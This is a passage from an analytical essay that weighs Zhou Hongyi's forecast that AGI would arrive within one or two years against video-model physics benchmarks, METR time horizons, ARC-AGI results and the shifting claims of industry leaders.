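Yang and colleagues then tested Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super, which can produce both text and video, on the questions. It described both outcomes correctly in 63.1% of pairs and generated both correctly in 9.0%. Some gap is expected, since describing an outcome is easier than generating it frame by frame. Even when the researchers stated the right outcome in the prompt, the best of six open models got only 33.3% of pairs right. Part of the problem is therefore rendering the outcome, and poor videos may understate what a model has learned.

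*Video-Coder* (2026) improves the physics in generated videos by having an AI agent write a program that specifies how objects move, sometimes with a conventional physics simulator. The program renders a plain draft video for the generator to follow. This raised the video model MiniMax-H3's score on a test of physical plausibility by 24 points, to 78.19%. The improvement came from physics that the agent had written out explicitly, which the generator had not reliably reproduced from its training alone.

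Tests in which a model guides an agent's actions are the most relevant to Zhou's kitchen robot. World-in-World, an earlier study cited in *KineBench* (2026), found that a model's visual quality did not reliably predict whether an agent using it would succeed at tasks. This supports LeCun's distinction between making a plausible video and predicting the consequences of an action.

### Back to the tank

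A tank flattening a car, Zhou's example, is the usual outcome, as is a wine glass breaking on stone. A better test would pair it with a lorry driving into an inflatable decoy tank, which looks like armour but should crumple. Sora would have had to get both right to show that it understood force, as Zhou claimed it did. None of these studies ran that test, but the 2026 results suggest that even newer models would often show the decoy withstanding the collision.

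Zhou was right that video generators learn more from footage than how to move shapes around a flat picture. They can recombine familiar events, and some get reflections and water levels right. But the evidence doesn't support his claim that Sora understood the real world as a person does. The Cosmos3 result also counts against his belief that video would teach a machine far more about the world than text could, since the model handled physics much better in words than in pictures.

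A perfect score on all these tests would not make a video model generally intelligent. The conventional simulators that researchers used to make the reference videos already calculate collisions far more accurately than any video generator, and nobody considers them intelligent. They can't decide what is worth simulating or use the results to plan a day's work. A video model with flawless physics would be an excellent component of a system that could do those things, but someone would still have to build the rest of the system.

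## Did AGI arrive on Zhou's schedule?

If Zhou's forecast was "one or two years", the deadline was February 2025 at the earliest and February 2026 at the latest. AGI had plainly not arrived by the first date. Whether it had arrived by the second depends on the definition of AGI, which Zhou did not give in his post.

### February 2025

METR, a research group that tests AI models, has one of the more concrete measures of progress. It compares models with skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, to find a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model fails half the time. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Failing half of all hour-long tasks, and more of the longer ones, would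 be unacceptable in a human engineer.

Models also failed at tasks that need no training. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In May 2025, three months after the first deadline, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3%.

Zhou did not claim that AGI had arrived. On 25 February 2025, just over a week after the one-year mark, he lectured to about 3,000 people at Tsinghua University and online. 古 (2025) reports in *周鸿祎受邀到清华授课 解读DeepSeek如何重塑全球AI格局* that he opened by restating ten predictions about AI that he had made before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 that January. The first was that traditional progress towards AGI was slowing and needed a new path. He had said something similar to alumni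 of Xi'an Jiaotong University on 12 January. 环球网 (2025) reported in *周鸿祎西安交大校友会演讲* that he argued there that foreign developers had run into obstacles in building "super AI" and that question-answering systems such as GPT were near their limit.

That is almost the opposite of the mood of his Sora post, and his enthusiasm had been fading for some time. In November 2024 he told 任 and 杨 that people should not underestimate the future of large models or overestimate their current state. He said a general model was dazzling at first use, but close questioning showed that it had no knowledge of a particular business.

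In the same interview he predicted that fully self-driving cars would arrive "within one or two years". He had already given the same period for AGI and for China to narrow its gap with the United States. Careful estimates for three such different problems would be unlikely to match, so "one or two years" looks more like Zhou's way of saying "soon".

### February 2026

The second deadline is harder to judge because the people building the most advanced systems disagreed about how close they were to AGI. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, compared the views of several who spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos a few weeks before the deadline.

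Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. He put it five to ten years away and thought one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. The systems still could not learn from a few examples or keep learning as they worked, and their long-term memory, reasoning and planning needed to improve. Hassabis sets a high bar, defining AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. Such a system would have to come up with conjectures that others try to prove, as well as solve hard equations.

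Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was not at Davos, had said that AI was already starting to slip past AGI towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans combined. If Altman was right, Zhou's forecast had come true weeks before its deadline. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected models to do the work of all software developers within a year and Nobel-level research in several fields within two. But all three men run companies that sell AI, and a test published soon afterwards contradicts Altman's claim more clearly than the others'.

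That test was ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It puts the player into small interactive environments without instructions, so the player must work out the goal and how to reach it by trial and error. Humans could solve every environment, and the leading models scored under 1%. An AI that is already passing human level should not fail almost completely at tasks people can do without preparation.

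The models were much better at software. If growth was steady between METR's figures for March 2025 and November 2026, the time horizon in February 2026 was roughly six hours. This estimate is rough because METR added harder tasks along the way. Six hours is a large advance on one hour but far short of a project lasting months.

### The months since

AI has advanced very quickly since the deadline. By November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. That month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). So the clearest evidence against AGI in February 2026 had largely disappeared within nine months.

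An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis also appeared in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. Very few mathematicians could have contributed to the proof, let alone an average person. It still does not meet the condition Hassabis set at Davos, because Riemann had supplied the conjecture.

Hassabis also changed his forecast. In January 2026 he said AGI was five to ten years away, but in October he expected it within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'*. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would exist before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, which is a much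 lower bar than Hassabis's. Even with that lower bar, Legg was still making a forecast, while Zhou had already said AGI was here.

### Zhou's changing account of AGI

In March 2026, a month after the two-year limit of his prediction, Zhou said that agents had reached the level of AGI. An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. By AGI he meant AI smarter than an average person, and he said it did not have to be an Einstein.

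In October he sounded quite different. In an interview published by TMTPost (2026), *周鸿祎谈AI*, he accused American companies of "switching concepts" when they announced that the AGI era had begun. He said they defined AGI as AI that, with agents, could roughly outdo an ordinary person, "and that counts as the AGI era", rather than as AI as brilliant as Einstein. He had used the same definition seven months earlier, including the contrast with Einstein.

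The two statements can be reconciled, because someone can consistently believe that agents already outdo the average person and that self-improvement does not guarantee AGI. Zhou's complaint was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build a better AI, which then helps to build a better one. He objected to what he saw as a switch, with American companies talking as if this process necessarily led to AGI. He said nobody yet had a mature method for it, though he accepted that OpenAI and Anthropic were making progress internally.

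But that explains only half of the passage. Zhou went on to treat the average-person definition as part of the trick, a way to claim a grand title by lowering the standard. If it is a trick, he had used it too. He might reply that saying agents have reached a certain level is more modest than proclaiming a new era, and that has some merit. But in the interview he didn't make that distinction or mention that he had ever used the definition.

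His tone may have changed because of how he saw the companies' motives. He thought they were responding to pressure from Chinese models, which developers can freely download, and wanted Washington to regulate latecomers and tighten sanctions on China. In March he had used "AGI" to praise agents, but by October he treated it as an American marketing claim. TMTPost reports that agents are one of the two businesses 360 has chosen to compete in, along with AI security.

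Between these two statements, at a security conference on 24 June 2026, Zhou said that AI would not fully replace employees because people would still have to clean up after its mistakes. Agents could not work by themselves, he said, and someone had to assess their results, as DoNews (2026) reported in *周鸿祎：AI不能完全取代人*. This fits badly with his first statement but does not refute his claim about AGI, since human employees also make mistakes and have managers to check them. It does show that by AGI he meant something like a very clever person who still needs supervision.

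By September Zhou was treating the date as almost a side issue. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be able to do all digital work by the end of 2027. Zhou softened "all" to "the vast majority" when he summarised the prediction, and 快科技 (2026) reported in *周鸿祎谈马斯克最疯狂的预言* that his main concern was who would own the best AI. He said that if a few giant companies monopolised it, ordinary people would get none of the new wealth.

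### Scoring the forecast

Zhou's prediction is defensible by the average-person standard. He said in March 2026 that agents had reached it, and if so, they probably did at about the time his two years ran out. But the standard can give almost any answer, depending on the tasks chosen. On exams, AI had outdone the average person before Sora existed. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, which most people would fail. If that were enough, AGI would have arrived about a year before Zhou wrote that it might be one or two years away.

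If the standard covers everything an average person can do, AI did not meet it in February 2026. The environments in ARC-AGI-3 are one reason. Zhou's own kitchen robot is another, since an average person can fry tomatoes with eggs. At Davos, Yann LeCun, who had left Meta to found his own company, pointed out that there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves everywhere. Zhou's verdict therefore holds only for a selection of digital tasks, and he chose the standard after seeing the results. His prediction is fairly judged as partly correct, mostly because of how he defined AGI.

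By Hassabis's standard, the forecast failed at both deadlines. In January 2026 he listed many abilities that AI still lacked, and in October he continued to place AGI in the future. Zhou said only that AGI "may" arrive that soon, so his statement wasn't strictly false. The forecast still failed, because there is no point in shortening an estimate from ten years to one or two unless the early date is reasonably likely.

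Zhou does better if the question is only whether AGI was much nearer than ten years away. His outer deadline was February 2026, and ten years from his post is February 2034. If AGI arrives before the midpoint, February 2030, his two years will have been closer to the truth than the ten they replaced. Hassabis's January estimate pointed to somewhere between 2031 and 2036, which favored the ten-year figure, but his October estimate points to late 2028 or 2029, which favors Zhou. One expert's change of mind in nine months is enough to reverse the result, so it isn't settled.

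Others also predicted AGI in well under ten years. Kai-Fu Lee predicted seven years, and Li Hang predicted five for AGI under a specific definition. Based on current forecasts, Li Hang's figure may be closer than Lee's or Zhou's.

### Was video the way there?

Zhou's forecast may have been roughly right for the wrong reason. He expected AGI to come soon because machines would learn about the world from cameras, films and online video, but the gains since then have come mostly from other sources.

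The biggest change was in how developers train language models. The older method, pretraining, has a model predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning then has the model attempt problems and rewards it when it succeeds, so it learns to favor approaches that lead to right answers. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning, check their steps and go back when something fails. The method suits mathematics and programming especially well because a computer can often check whether an answer is correct or a program runs, while grading a video of a falling glass is much harder.

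Zhou saw this early. In the February 2025 lecture, a year after he had found the direction towards AGI in Sora, he said that R1 had found humanity's direction towards AGI and was not the same species as pretrained models such as GPT-4o. In 古's account of the lecture, Zhou listed the growing importance of models that handle images, sound and video as one of several trends, and video generation came up as a feature of 360's own app. By May 2025 he was describing long chains of reasoning as the key sign that models were approaching human intelligence, according to 古's *周鸿祎清华论坛谈AI发展趋势* (2025). In the same speech he called the ability to handle images and sound indispensable, but he presented it as a way for models to cope with more varied tasks.

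The next step was to give reasoning models tools and let them work for hours. Most of the progress in METR's figures is of this kind. In October 2026, Zhou described two kinds of work with code that companies had offered as evidence for AGI, programming in 2025 and finding security flaws in 2026.

However, these measures favour text. Software tasks don't test whether a model would be better at cooking after watching a million cookery videos. Some leading models can also take in video, and only their developers know how much training on video has helped. Progress has been slower in physical common sense, where Zhou's argument was strongest, as he would have predicted for machines that had learned mostly from text.

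No one has fully tried Zhou's route from video to AGI. When OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, it said that large-scale training on video was still at an early stage compared with training on language. It still considered world simulation essential for AI that understands the physical world. Zhou has cited ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 as support for his view. Better clips do support the claim that models can learn a good deal from video, but even the later Seedance 2.5 did no better than guessing on the paired experiments. Showing that video leads to general intelligence would require different evidence, such as a model that reasons or plans better because it was trained on video.

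OpenAI closed the Sora product on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after launching it as a social app. The closure doesn't show whether models learn well from video. OpenAI announced the date on its Sora 2 page without giving a reason. The app was expensive to run by design, because people made videos free of charge, within limits set by the available computing power. At launch, the company's only plan for income was to charge for extra videos when demand was too high. An app like that can fail as a business even if its model is learning a great deal about physics, and a company can go on training video models without offering them to the public. The closure does suggest that OpenAI did not consider the product indispensable.

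LeCun told his audience at Davos that nobody would reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone, and his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, hopes to build world models from video. Zhou made much the same case for learning from cameras in 2024. But LeCun also thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and he prefers abstract prediction to generating pixels. If LeCun succeeds, Zhou will have been right about learning from video but wrong about Sora, which combined a language model with pixel generation.
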